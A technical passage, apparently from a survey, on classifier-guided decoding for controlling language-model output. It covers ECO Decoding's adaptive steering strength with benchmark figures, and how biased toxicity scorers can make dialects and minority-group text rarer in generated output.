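Caching the prefix and running candidates in parallel shortens the wait, but the base model must still process every candidate. The quantile rule could avoid these extra runs if a network predicted ten quantiles for every token at once. With GPT-2's vocabulary, however, that network would need about 500,000 outputs instead of ten, and Han and colleagues found even one value per token hard to learn.

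### Fluency at high strength

Strong steering can damage fluency because it overrides the base model even where its confidence is justified. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.999, perhaps because grammar requires it. With a control exponent of 1, another token with the remaining 0.001 would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to lead to the attribute to become equally probable. With an exponent of 30, it would only have to be about 1.26 times as likely.

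Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, vary the strength from token to token instead. Their rule is

p′(x) ∝ p(x)^a · h(x)^(λb),

where h(x) is the classifier's probability of the attribute after token x. The exponent a is 1 + 1/(1 + the entropy of the base model's top candidates), and b is the same for the classifier's scores. Entropy is low when one candidate stands out, so a is highest when the base model is confident, and b is highest when the classifier clearly prefers one token. Shin and colleagues always choose the most likely token, so only the ratio of the two exponents matters, and the effective strength stays between half and twice λ.

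They tested this on replies to everyday dialogues, using a 176-million-parameter dialogue model. Director and DASC are later methods that predict the attribute for all tokens with less computation than FUDGE.

| Method | Intended emotion, fixed strength | Intended emotion, ECO | Intended dialogue act, fixed strength | Intended dialogue act, ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 77.0% | 81.0% | 41.1% | 46.4% |
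| Director | 79.9% | 82.8% | 71.0% | 71.6% |
| DASC | 74.7% | 75.7% | 42.6% | 47.2% |

An automatic grammar score changed by less than 0.1 points in every case, so the better control did not measurably reduce fluency. But the benefit was smaller in larger models. With Director, emotion control improved by 2.9 points on the small model, 0.4 on a 1.1-billion-parameter version and 0.2 on Llama 2 7B, or three more correct replies out of 1,286. The rule is also a heuristic, since its exponents are not derived from a target for the finished text.

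### When the scorer is wrong

A steered model can inherit its scorer's mistakes. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that methods including PPLM and GeDi made models worse at handling African-American English and text that mentions minority groups. It traced this to accidental correlations in the toxicity datasets. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found a similar loss for texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. It also found that, after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the scorer about the texts it still rated as toxic. The size of these effects may have changed since 2021.

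More accurate token weights would not stop a biased classifier from making a dialect rarer in the generated text. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of harmless texts in one dialect and 2% of all other texts. Conditioning exactly on texts that pass the classifier would lower that dialect's share from 5% to 4.1%. If a single early token reveals the dialect, raising that token's weight to the power of 30 would lower the share to about 0.01%.

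Scores also depend on the classifier. In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment test, two classifiers trained on film reviews detected the intended sentiment in 95.0% and 97.6% of GeDi's texts, while a third, trained on Yelp reviews, detected it in 81.0%. GeDi's guide was also trained on film reviews, so its weights may match the first two classifiers better than sentiment in general.

False alarms matter most when the target is rare. Suppose 0.1% of a model's texts are abusive, and a scorer flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Exact conditioning on a flag would produce abusive text only 8% of the time. Conditioning on no flag would lower the share of abusive texts from 0.1% to 0.01%. No choice of token weights based on the same flag could reliably lower it further, because the scorer rates the remaining abusive texts as harmless.
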